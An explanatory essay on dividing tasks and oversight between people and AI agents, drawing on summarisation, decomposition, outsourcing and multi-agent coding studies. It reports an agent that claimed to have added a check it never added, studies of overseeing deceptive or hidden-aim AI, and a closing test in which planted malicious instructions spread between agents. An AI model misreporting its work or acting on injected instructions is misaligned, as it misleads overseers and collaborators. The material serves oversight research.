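*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the first large trial of divided oversight on a real task, summarising novels. It used GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. The researchers cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of summaries, until one summary remained. At each level, people wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text the model had just read, so nobody had to read the whole book. Collecting training data from people who had read the books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

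For the final evaluation, readers of 40 recent books rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a six, as did some human summaries, but on average the model's summaries scored much lower than human ones. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, since they contained errors from all the levels below.

Some errors came directly from dividing the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but without it the model reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues had anticipated this problem and gave the model as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit. These summaries can't help with a detail in a mystery that turns out to matter 200 pages later, or with a resentment that builds through incidents too minor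 to appear in any chapter summary.

Wu and colleagues fixed the method of division in advance. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get better answers by having models do more work per question, describes fixed divisions as well suited to tasks with a known process. Its example is software engineering, where a model can go through design, coding, review and testing in order. But a fixed division can't adapt to the particular case.

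Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, used records of people repairing programs to train a model to divide them. GPT-4 had written faulty solutions to 30 competition problems. The trained model rewrote each solution as a set of smaller functions, each with a description of its purpose, and the researchers checked that the test output stayed the same. They then gave programmers either the original or a divided version to repair. The study used 177 hours of work by 30 programmers, 11 of them experts, including medallists in informatics olympiads.

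The less skilled programmers fully repaired 63.3 percent of the divided programs, compared with 30 percent of the originals, and the experts fully repaired 90 percent, compared with 56.7 percent. The less skilled group also reached a 68 percent test pass rate in 12 minutes instead of 40. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, and division helped little with programs that people could repair in under 25 minutes.

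To teach the model which divisions help, Wen and colleagues defined a score called assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after someone has worked on it for time t, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the time allowed. Suppose a program passes 40 percent of its tests for the first 30 minutes of an hour, and all of them after that. Its score is 0.4 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 42 out of a possible 60. If a division of the work let someone find and fix the fault after ten minutes, the score would be 54.

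When people compared two divisions of a program without trying the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A standard measure of how much a program branches did equally badly. GPT-4, given a few examples of past repairs, chose correctly 78.1 percent of the time. Choosing how to display a finished program is different from choosing how to share out a project, but the result gives managers and overseers reason not to trust a division just because it looks tidy.

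This success gives little support to factored cognition, however, because each programmer had the problem, the complete program and some sample tests, and could move between the functions until they found the fault. In effect, Wen and colleagues gave one reader a better-organised program. They also didn't test the subtle faults that people tend to overlook, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

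### Sub-tasks and strong models

In 2026, two related studies tested whether dividing questions still helps ordinary people oversee much stronger models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions where GPT-5-mini was least sure of its overall answer and had it divide each one into about nine sub-tasks. The model attempted them all, passed any sub-task it was less than 80 percent confident about to a person, and then combined the results.

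Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that needed a web search. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The participants were not experts, so they may have supplied steps they didn't understand. The final comparison used only 122 questions from eight sources, about 15 per source, so a change of 25 points may reflect about four questions.

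The method made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception, because the sub-tasks left out the question of deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be pursuing a hidden aim while talking about gardening, the model produced sub-tasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A person could complete every sub-task correctly without considering the question the overseer wanted answered.

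*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct this. In its version, one of Google's Gemini models first stated the overall objective and explained how each sub-task served it. The model filled in the answers it was confident of, which the person could edit, and left the others blank. It then divided the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review. Across the whole study, 416 people gave 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions, many about unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

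The accuracy of the majority answer of three people rose from 62.5 percent without help to 64.5 percent with sub-tasks. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini by itself got right, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on questions it got wrong. Because Gemini was right on about 63 percent of the questions, the improvement added roughly seven points to overall accuracy and the decline subtracted about five.

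For oversight, the decline matters more, because an overseer who already has the model's answers gains little when people agree with the correct ones. She needs people to correct the wrong ones, and people working with sub-tasks corrected about two-fifths fewer of them. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans, 84.9 percent compared with 89.7 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish cause, so differences between the groups may account for some of these results.

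The way people used the sub-tasks suggests an explanation. On one set of questions, about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the answers and in most sessions left nothing blank, so people were reading its finished work one part at a time. Wen and colleagues' programmers could change a function and run the program to see whether they were right, but most of Shi and colleagues' participants had no comparable way to test an answer. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model's, or giving them evidence without a verdict. Both ideas seem more promising than dividing the question more finely, because they keep people's judgments independent of the model's.

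If a task can't be divided, its supervision may still be. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes giving the whole task to experts in different fields and asking each which answers they can rule out. No doctor could confirm a model's diagnosis across every branch of medicine, but a cardiologist could say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. A model can learn from many such partial judgments. The method needs a known list of possible answers, so it would suit diagnosis better than writing a billing program.

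### How much each worker should know

The German bank's vendors could learn its business before they wrote any code, while a participant in Ought's reading tests had 90 seconds and could not see the rest of the problem. Vendors lack context because it is expensive to acquire, and a sensible client pays for some of it. Ought withheld context on purpose, to keep the written record complete and each step easy to imitate. Its participants were like a programmer who has the rule for merged accounts but doesn't know the reason for it and can't ask the bank.

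Models can now read an entire novel at once, so a model summarising one chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* could read the others too, and would be unlikely to mistake a dance for a marriage. A model checking the bank's fee calculation could also read the code that records cancelled payments. The failures in the relay, the film reviews and the book summaries came largely from limits on what each worker could read, and those limits no longer apply to models.

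They still apply to the overseer. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, X had the full context even in the toy problems, and only H worked from small parts of it. More room for context should therefore improve the sub-answers without making them easier for H to check. If a copy of X reports that nothing in 10,000 pages of design documents affects the fees, H can either trust it or divide the question again and face the same choice with each part. A worker who doesn't know what an answer is for has little opportunity to slant it, so giving X the full context also loses some of the protection that Ought wanted.

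The best arrangement is probably to give the models as much context as they can use and to choose sub-tasks that the overseer can check. Wen and colleagues' results support this for programs that people can run and test. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study knew the overall objective and could see how each sub-task served it, but they still corrected fewer of the model's errors than people who worked without its help.

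## Writing down what is wanted

After choosing her sub-tasks, an overseer has to describe each one to a model or a person who may know nothing else about what she wants. She cannot include everything, so her readers have to fill some gaps themselves. If the bank asks for invoices in date order, it need not explain that March comes before April, because every programmer knows that. But only the bank's own staff know what "the usual tariff" means, so a request that uses the phrase has to explain it to anyone else. A specification works when its readers fill the gaps as the client would have, so whether a task can be specified depends partly on who will read the description.

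Some large jobs can therefore go to a stranger with very little explanation. A client can order an upgrade to the latest version of a database in one sentence, because the manufacturer has published what that version does and how to install it. Other gaps in the instructions, such as the order of items in a menu, do no harm because the client would accept any sensible choice. Gaps cause trouble when they have one right answer that the stranger cannot look up.

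### One specification, four systems

Anda and colleagues could observe how outside companies filled the gaps in a single specification, because 35 consultancies bid for Simula's system and four built it. Three people with no other role in the project wrote the 11-page specification. They focused on what the system should do, but also asked for screens like those of Simula's existing web system. The companies all considered the requirements well specified for a system of this size.

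Their prices still differed greatly. The standard deviation of the 35 bids was about two-thirds of the average price, while tenders for Norwegian road projects of similar cost varied less than a third as much. Companies that charged more did not plan to take longer or to spend a larger share of their effort on analysis and design. Part of the spread probably had nothing to do with the specification, since a company may bid low to enter a new market. But half of the bidders had already bid on a less complete specification, and their new bids varied less than those of companies seeing the requirements for the first time. One might expect this if some of the spread came from different readings of the document.

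Simula kept conditions for the four chosen companies as similar as it could. Each team had a project manager and two developers with about three years of experience, and all the teams sent their questions by e-mail or through the same issue-tracking system. The most expensive company charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest.

Although everyone thought the specification was clear, Simula's staff still had to clarify requirements, attend design meetings, and test and install the systems. They spent 155 hours on the cheapest company's project and between 85 and 108 on each of the others. At the 60 euros an hour that Anda and colleagues assumed, those 155 hours cost 9,300 euros, roughly what the company charged for the whole system. With the client's time included, the most expensive system cost only 3.4 times as much as the cheapest.

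After delivery, the researchers compared the systems in three ways. They counted the faults found during use, giving more weight to severe ones. The usability specialists had 18 people, most of them doctoral students at Simula, carry out three typical tasks. Two experienced programmers read the code, one for 60 hours and the other for 16, to judge how easy it would be to maintain. The researchers combined these opinions with measurements of the code's structure.

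| Company | Price | Reliability | Usability score | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Second lowest | Good | 113 | Good |
| B | Second highest | Good | 86 | Poor |
| C | Lowest | Poor | 84 | Poor |
| D | Highest | Fair | 117 | Good |

Simula had thoroughly tested each system for the functions in the specification, so the researchers expected only minor differences in those functions and did not compare them. The systems differed more in qualities that the specification covered less well. A higher price did not reliably buy these qualities, since Company A did better than the more expensive Company B on two of the three measures and equally well on the third.

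Usability was the most consistent of the three by the researchers' measure, with a standard deviation of 17 percent of the average score, compared with 46 percent for maintainability and about 48 percent for faults. Anda and colleagues noted that the specification had covered usability more clearly than the other two, and that this might have contributed to the similar usability results. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from one document and four companies. The usability score also has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the percentage. The averages also hide differences between tasks, as the cheapest company's system did very badly on one of the three tasks and very well on the other two.

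The researchers found only one fault that two systems shared. If a gap in the specification had misled the vendors, several of them would probably have made the same mistake, so most of the faults seem to have come from the programming. This reading is tentative because there were few faults in total.

The companies had to guess how much Simula cared about maintainability. The cheapest company put little effort into design and produced a small program that would be hard to extend. Company B made its design too elaborate for the job. It had taken its method from a textbook. The researchers suspected that it thought Simula expected this, although Simula had encouraged it to use whatever method it found most suitable.

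Anda and colleagues recommend putting requirements of this kind into the call for tender. That is sound advice for a client who can state them, but the researchers knew of no validated way to measure how maintainable a whole system is, and vendors can read "easy to maintain" almost any way they like. The researchers describe, but did not use, a method of choosing representative changes and measuring how much work each one takes. A client could write such a test into the specification so that the vendor knows what "easy" means, at least for changes of that sort.

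### Rules that nobody had written down

Simula ordered a small, new system. Most of the six Indian projects that Dibbern and colleagues studied were harder to describe, because the work had to replace or fit into software that the German bank had been changing for years. The researchers held 27 interviews with people on both sides, each lasting one to three hours. The bank's extra costs came from four kinds of work.

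| Extra cost | What the client's staff did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Worked out what the software must do, and sometimes how to build it | Drew up a storyboard for a web portal because the vendor's staff had not asked questions |
| Knowledge transfer | Explained the business and its existing systems | Gave the same explanations to the vendor's team again and again |
| Coordination | Fitted the two sides' work together | Vetted almost every member of the vendor's team for a payments project |
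| Control | Made sure that the vendor's work served the bank's aims | Built a technical version of their own to judge whether the vendor's was right |

These costs were high in a project that the researchers call FRONTEND. The German bank wanted to merge two current-account systems into a new one. Its staff had built up the old software over almost 30 years, and the code contained business rules that the business unit no longer knew about. The documentation was extensive but had gaps, and only a few people understood how everything fitted together. The bank had expected the vendor to recover the rules by analyzing the code with its own tools, but this did not work. The vendor was supposed to do 60 percent of the work, but one manager estimated that it did 30 percent and the bank's staff did 70.

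CORPACCESS was a project to maintain two programs that gave corporate customers access to electronic payments. Most of the work consisted of standard upgrades to the operating system, the database and the programming language. The vendor needed to know some of the German bank's technical standards, but a competent engineer would already know most of the rest, and the client could document most of the processes. Extra costs were low, and the client's staff made an average of 3 remarks each about them in their interviews, compared with 6.5 on FRONTEND.

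The two projects differed in more than the kind of task. On CORPACCESS, the vendor's project leader and one other team member had already worked on a related project for the German bank, so they started with some relevant knowledge. A third project, the web portal, needed even less client-specific knowledge than CORPACCESS, yet it cost the client somewhat more in extra work. Staff departures do not explain FRONTEND's costs, because turnover there was low by Indian standards. All of these comparisons rely on the researchers' judgement, because nobody at the German bank had recorded the hours and the researchers rated each project's extra costs from what people told them.

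The real project closest to the billing program was CORPORATEPAY, a system for billing corporate customers under flexible conditions, including rebates. The vendor was responsible for the functional specification, and the client's staff found many gaps when they inspected it. One staff member complained that the vendor's team did not question anything it received. The client, a German bank, eventually took back every task except the programming.

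### Teaching the vendor or directing it

Whether a client should teach the vendor its business or send detailed instructions depends on how much work will follow. Suppose the bank needs 200 hours to teach the vendor's team how its fees work. After that, each change to the program takes 5 hours to explain, whereas a specification detailed enough for people who don't know the business takes 25. Teaching saves 20 hours per change, so it pays for itself after ten changes:

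changes needed = hours of teaching ÷ hours saved per change = 200 ÷ 20 = 10

If half the team leaves every year and the bank needs 100 hours to teach the replacements, it has to order five changes a year to recover those hours. The German bank had this problem on CORPORATEPAY, where a key person at the vendor acquired valuable knowledge and then left for good.

A written specification remains when people leave, but a client can write down only what it knows and can put into words. Dibbern and colleagues argue that specifications become an inefficient substitute for teaching when the work depends heavily on client-specific knowledge, because much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully state it. The problem was worse in FRONTEND, because nobody could have specified the rules that the business unit had forgotten.

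In practice the German bank usually needed both written specifications and teaching. On INTERCHANGE, a project to maintain an old payment platform, the manager estimated that about 60 percent of the knowledge was on paper and the rest in people's heads. Outside consultants wrote detailed specifications at the start, but the client's staff still had to teach a lot.

Language models make it easy to pass on anything that is already in writing, because a model can read the manuals and the code in minutes and reread them for every new task. A current model might also find rules in 30-year-old code that the vendor's tools missed. But the code shows only what a system does. If the old program charges merged accounts the older tariff, a model cannot tell from the code whether the bank promised this to its customers or a programmer forgot to handle the case. Somebody at the bank has to decide whether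 the new program should do the same.

The overseer's priorities, such as how she weighs cost against waiting times in Christiano and colleagues' transit example, are also client-specific knowledge. Amplification teaches them to a model through her answers, which is closer to bringing the vendor's staff into the client's office than to sending them a specification. It has a similar weakness, in that the model may learn the wrong lesson from her answers without anyone noticing.

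### Freelance projects with complete briefs

Clients on freelance marketplaces do manage to describe many jobs to strangers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, to measure how much remote work AI agents can complete from beginning to end. The projects include video animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

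Each project has a brief, a folder of input files, and the finished work that a professional produced. An agent receives only the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

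Mazeika and colleagues first gave evaluators a detailed list of criteria for each project. But an agent's work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design, so the evaluators work from a finished example instead. The briefs were good enough for professionals, who filled the gaps with the ordinary standards of their trade, but the researchers could not turn them into a full written account of what makes the result acceptable.

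In one brief, for example, the client wants a web game in which players merge falling objects. The files must total less than 5 megabytes, which anyone can check, and the game must make a "satisfying" sound when an object drops into the container. A developer who has never met the client can choose that sound, because most players would agree on what sounds satisfying. If the client had asked for the sound from its old television advertisement, the developer would have needed the recording.

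In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Few of the rejections suggest that the briefs were at fault. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete work in 35.7 percent and corrupted files in 17.6 percent, and some submissions had more than one of these problems. Some agents produced eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, a mistake that more detail in the brief would not have prevented.

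In less than a year, the best agents tested went from completing one project in 40 to about one in six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the summer of 2026, reports a top score of 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The improvement came partly from better models and partly from a second agent that played a demanding client. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the summer results, describes how this agent opened the files, compared them with the brief item by item and sent the work back for correction. It continued until it accepted the work or reached the spending limit, which was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Such a critic is most useful when the brief is complete, because it is unlikely to catch the absence of something the client forgot to mention.

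The briefs in the index were complete because Mazeika and colleagues selected and prepared them that way. They left out work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team, and required each brief and its files to contain all the information needed. The person who had finished the job supplied the brief, and the researchers asked them about anything unclear or missing. The researchers kept the client's wording where they could, but rearranged each brief under the same three headings. An agent therefore receives a description that someone has already used to complete the job and that the researchers have checked for gaps.

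It is hard to say how much easier this makes the projects. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the website where the researchers recruited most of the freelancers. They dropped many of the others for reasons unrelated to the quality of the briefs, such as privacy. They also excluded some kinds of writing because AI could already do much of that work, which makes the index harder. But they left out back-end development, the part of a website's software that users never see, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. The index also lacks desktop and mobile applications. Neither the bank's billing program nor most of the projects that Dibbern and colleagues studied would have qualified.

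The index is good evidence that agents can do a growing share of well-described freelance work, but we can learn little from it about how often clients can write such descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues similarly warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out.

Tests at the research group Epoch AI come closer to work inside a particular organisation. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather their own context, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the following month,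 covers six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

These results fit the idea that agents do worse when they need to know about one particular organisation, but they don't establish it. Epoch's tasks differ from the freelance projects in many other ways, and the scores measure different things. An agent could satisfy 65 percent of the criteria on every task and still produce nothing a client would accept. A better test would be to give agents the same tasks twice, once with the organisation's background knowledge written out and once without it.

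### Asking or guessing

In the original tests for the index, Mazeika and colleagues told every agent, "Do not ask any questions." This was reasonable, since the briefs were meant to be complete and no client was waiting to reply. But those scores don't measure whether agents would ask about an unclear instruction if they were allowed to. When a brief had a gap, an agent had to guess, whether or not it noticed the gap. The evaluators saw only the finished work, which might look the same in both cases.

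Whether a worker should ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of correcting it > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes 15 minutes of the bank's time and a wrong guess takes ten hours to find and correct. The worker should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is more than 2.5 percent. But the worker has to estimate that chance, and a programmer who has never heard of the older tariff will charge merged accounts the current one and see no reason to ask. An agent with the same specification would also see no reason to ask, however willing it is to ask questions.

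People from the German bank said repeatedly that their Indian colleagues seldom told them when they had not understood something. Dibbern and colleagues attribute this largely to a working culture with more respect for hierarchy, though they acknowledge that their own German background may have biased them, and one vendor said that culture was never a problem. Inexperience may have mattered as much, because it takes some knowledge of the client's business to see what a specification has left out. When the vendor's staff did ask questions about the web portal, a manager could tell from the questions that they had not understood how the page was supposed to work.

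The client's staff found ways to expose misunderstandings that nobody had raised. On FRONTEND, they had the vendor's team explain back what it had learned. On SUBSIDPAY, a project to maintain a heavily customised payment program, the vendor spent a long time taking a document in a completely different direction from what the client wanted. After that, the client asked to see partial results earlier.

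An overseer can do much the same with an agent. Before it starts, she can ask it to list its assumptions and to say what the program should do in a few difficult cases. She will probably learn more from its answers about those cases than from a summary, because a language model can restate a brief fluently without understanding it. If the bank asks what fee a customer with two merged accounts should pay, a wrong answer will reveal the misunderstanding before the agent has written any code. This works only if someone at the bank knows the right answer and thinks to ask about merged accounts.

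Agents also make it cheap to find out what a client wants by showing her drafts. In the 2025 tests, an agent's attempt at a project cost an average of $2.34, compared with $633 for the professionals' work. Attempts by newer agents can cost much more, but a client who cannot describe the logo she wants can still afford to look at several and say what is wrong with each. For a logo, this may work better than writing a specification. Drafts would help the bank with the layout of its invoices, but much less with the fees, because nobody can tell from a draft invoice which rule produced the amount.

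## Communication between sites and between AI agents

Once work begins, people find gaps in the specification and parts that don't fit together, and they need answers from each other. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) measured how much longer the work takes when those people are at different sites.

They studied two departments of Lucent, the company whose integration problems Herbsleb and Grinter had described. Department A had about 145 people in Britain, Germany and India, who wrote software for switching telephone calls. Department B had about 90 people in the American Midwest and Ireland, who wrote software for managing networks. All the sites belonged to Lucent except one of the two in India, which belonged to an outside contractor.

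### Waiting for the other site

Both departments handled every new feature and every repair as a modification request. A board decided which requests to accept and assigned each of those to an owner, who had to find anyone else whose help was needed. The tracking system recorded who opened each request and the author, time and size of each code change. Herbsleb and Mockus measured the interval from the first change to the last. They called a request distributed if the people in its record worked at more than one site.

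In Department A, requests took an average of 5 days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when they were spread across sites. In Department B, the averages were 7 and 18 days. The data covered more than 7,000 requests over two years. These times exclude any wait before the first change, such as time the owner spent looking for the right person.

A survey of Department A suggests that some of the time went to waiting for people at other sites. Over the past month, employees reported waiting for information, a discussion or a decision about as often from other sites (1.9 times) as from their own (2.1 times). But the average wait was 2.4 days for another site and 0.9 days for their own.

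In a typical week, they dealt with 16 people at their own site and 5 elsewhere. They spoke to most of their local colleagues at least once a day and to most of their distant ones less than once a week. They found it harder to work out whom to contact at another site, and heard less about changes of plan. They also said that they helped overloaded colleagues equally at every site, but that distant colleagues helped them less than local ones did. These two statements can hardly both be true, because everyone is a distant colleague to people at other sites. People may not notice much of the help they get from other sites.

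### More people on each request

To find out why distributed requests took longer, Herbsleb and Mockus fitted a statistical model to each department's records. In outline it was:

log(interval) = a + b₁ log(people) + b₂ log(changes) + b₃ log(modules) + b₄ distributed + other factors

Here "people" is the number of people who opened the request or changed code for it, "changes" measures the request's size, and "modules" is the number of modules it touched. "Distributed" is 1 if the request involved more than one site and 0 otherwise. The other factors were the date, the severity of the problem and whether the request was a repair.

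Surprisingly, b₄ was not significantly different from zero in either department. Distributed requests did not take significantly longer than other requests with the same number of people, the same size and so on. A second analysis, of the links between the factors, found that distributed requests were not larger than others and did not touch more modules, but they involved more people, and requests with more people took longer.

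For example, suppose requests involving two people take 5 days and requests involving four take 13, wherever the people are. If 90% of single-site requests involve two people and 10% involve four, and distributed requests have the opposite split, single-site requests average 5.8 days and distributed requests average 12.2. Yet a manager who compared only two-person requests would find no difference between one site and several.

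Distance may still have caused the delay. If it slows work by drawing in more people, then controlling for the number of people hides its effect. Herbsleb and Mockus suggest several ways this could happen. An owner who can walk over to an expert may need only ten minutes of advice, and the expert doesn't appear in the record. If the expert is abroad, the owner may have to ask her to make the change herself, which adds a second person to the request and delays it until she has time. Or the owner may settle for two available colleagues who each know half of what is needed.

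The records would look much the same, however, if some requests took longer because they needed more kinds of expertise. Suppose a repair to the bank's billing program needs both the fee specialist and the person who understands merged accounts. If they happen to work in different countries, the repair will be both distributed and slow, but moving them into one building might not speed it up much. A request that is delayed for other reasons may also involve more people as time passes.

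Herbsleb and Mockus acknowledge that their explanations are speculative. Distance very likely had some effect, since people surveyed reported waiting longer for distant colleagues, but we can't tell from the survey how much of the 2.5-fold difference distance explains. The researchers also leave open whether outsourcing would give the same results.

The problem persisted in both departments. In Department A, the share of requests that involved more than one site rose from about 12 to 23 percent. In Department B, it varied between 24 and 45 percent with no clear trend.

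### Faster replies at IBM

A few years later, distance seemed to matter much less for a team at IBM. Its 151 members worked at 16 sites in North America and Europe, so this too was distributed development within one company. They were building Jazz, a platform for programmers who work apart, and used it themselves. In *Communication in Software Engineering Teams*, Nguyen (2009) measured how quickly they replied to one another in the comments on each work item, Jazz's equivalent of a modification request.

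For each work item, Nguyen calculated the average time between comments. The median was 2.4 days when all commenters were at one site, 3.0 days for two sites and 3.7 for three. The correlation between the number of sites and the reply time was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Nguyen concluded that distance had no practical effect. That slightly overstates the case, since the median reply time was about 50 percent longer for three sites than for one. Only about 6 percent of the items involved three or more sites, so they had little influence on the correlation.

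Jazz's tools probably helped, because they kept linked tasks, code changes and discussions in one place. A developer who was waiting for someone else's work could watch its progress without asking, whereas Lucent's developers relied heavily on telephone and e-mail. Many of the Jazz team had already worked on Eclipse, an earlier programming tool, and followed a process designed for distributed work, with six-week cycles. About half the people in the comment records formed a closely connected core with members from every main site, so most people had someone nearby who knew what was happening elsewhere. Nguyen also suggests that earlier studies exaggerated delay because they relied on people's memories. This may be true of Lucent's survey but not of its modification requests, which the tracking system timed.

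Sindhgatta, Sengupta and Datta (2011), in *Coping with distance*, found a clearer effect in an IBM project that used Jazz and had about 300 people at 35 sites. They timed each reply separately and sorted the replies by how many working hours the two people had in common. They objected to averaging over a whole work item, because most of its comments may pass between people at the same site. If nine local replies take 2 hours each and one distant reply takes 20, the average is 3.8 hours, which hides the long wait.

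| Working hours in common | Median time to reply |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8.2 hours |
| 2 to 3 | 3.4 hours |
| 5 to 6 | 2.8 hours |
| 7 to 8 | 1.4 hours |
| 9 (same time zone) | 1.7 hours |

These figures leave out replies that took more than five days, which were mostly planned updates. Two or three shared hours cut the wait by more than half. People in the same time zone replied slightly later than those with seven or eight shared hours, possibly because they had already talked in person.

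The project limited the damage from these waits partly by arranging the work around them. About 58 percent of exchanges took place within one time zone, and 99 percent of work items involved people in three time zones or fewer. People also worked late, and wrote about a fifth of all comments outside the hours of nine to six. Good tools, a sensible division of work and late hours all seem to have helped keep the effect of distance small at IBM. The studies don't show how much each helped, and reply times can't be compared directly with Lucent's measure, the time from first change to last.

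### Two agents and one program

AI agents can answer each other within seconds at any hour. If slow replies were the main obstacle to working apart, pairs of agents should do well. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on real open-source programs.

In each task, two agents each add one feature to the same program. In the bank's case, one agent might add a discount for early payment while the other adds a minimum fee. The researchers wrote joint solutions to prove that the features can coexist, but both usually require changes to the same code. Each agent works in its own copy of the program, sees only its own feature, and can message the other at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

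Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 percent of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The paired agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, but pairs that could not send messages succeeded about as often.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts, where both agents had changed the same lines in incompatible ways. They were especially useful when an agent opened with a plan, in which case the conflict rate was 29 percent instead of 52 percent. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what those lines should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines cleanly and still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. Lucent's interface diagrams had a similar gap.

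Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and sorted the causes into three groups. The largest, at 42 percent, was expectation, where an agent is told what its partner is doing but acts as if it had not been told. In one attempt, an agent said it would call a function that its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where it would put the code. The first agent then wrote its own part as though that code would not exist. In another exchange, quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent warned that copying its section into the partner's version would cause a conflict. The partner said it would add the complete section, and then did so.

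Failures of commitment made up 32 percent. One agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not look at the first agent's copy to verify it. The remaining 26 percent were failures of communication. An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, so both continued with assumptions that might not match.

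An earlier paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), named misalignment between agents as a major category of failure. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier paper also reported agents that ignored each other's messages and agents that checked their work incompletely or not at all. CooperBench's three causes don't include a separate category for incomplete or missing checks, though such a category would have exposed the missing check in the example above.

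The tasks were suitable for dividing between two developers. In a later version of the paper, from October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten under the same restrictions, while pairs of agents solved three in ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best pairs of agents failed about half the time. The later version also lists trouble with version control, the tools programmers use to combine their changes, as a main cause of failure.

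*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. If no pair could have passed those, a score of 25 percent on the full set would be about 35 percent on the rest. A single agent's score would rise in the same proportion, so the gap between one agent and two would remain. The broken tasks make it harder to explain how people could have solved nine in ten, unless they mostly worked on sound ones.

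On 46 of the tasks, success fell as the number of agents grew, from 69 percent with two to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. More agents probably also meant more features that had to work, which could explain part of the drop. Similarly, requests at Lucent took longer when they involved more people, but distance cannot explain the agents' results.

### Records in place of messages

Expectation and commitment failures happen after the agents have communicated, so Xue and colleagues replaced their agents' messages with structured records that the software running the agents could act on. A leading agent divided the program into modules and assigned them to three workers, which published two kinds of record.

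The first kind is a finding about a piece of code. If a worker discovers that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, it attaches this fact to the function. The software then shows the finding to any other worker that opens the function, so workers don't have to remember an earlier message and recognise that it now applies.

The second kind is a contract, which declares the interface of an unfinished module. The software creates a placeholder from the contract so that the other workers can start. When the module is ready, the software rejects it if it doesn't match the contract. If a worker changes a contract, the workers whose code depends on it cannot finish until they have read the new version.

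Xue and colleagues tried this on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole program from a description. CooperBench was not one of them. The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed across five models.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Team that exchanges free messages | 0.41 |
| One agent | 0.47 |
| Separate workers, with a manager who joins their code | 0.48 |
| Team that exchanges only records | 0.52 |

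The team with free messages did worse than one agent, as in CooperBench, but the team with records did better. The team with records finished 16.5 percent faster than the team with messages, but processed 46 percent more text than the single agent. In a trial with one model, a single agent was fastest and scored highest on small programs. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the number of workers, it assigned 39 of 104 programs to a single worker. The average score stayed the same and the work took 19 percent less time.

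The automatic check compares the form of the code, such as function names and accepted values, with the contract. It would not have caught the bank's double fee. If a contract said that the collecting module returns a list of transactions with their amounts, the module would satisfy it however it recorded cancelled payments. Agents still have to know that cancellations matter before they can write them into a contract.

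Records also limited what a compromised agent could do. When Xue and colleagues planted malicious instructions in one worker, it passed them on by message in 19 of 20 cases, and other workers acted on them in 8. Without messages, none of the instructions reached other workers. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could hide instructions in the records or the code.

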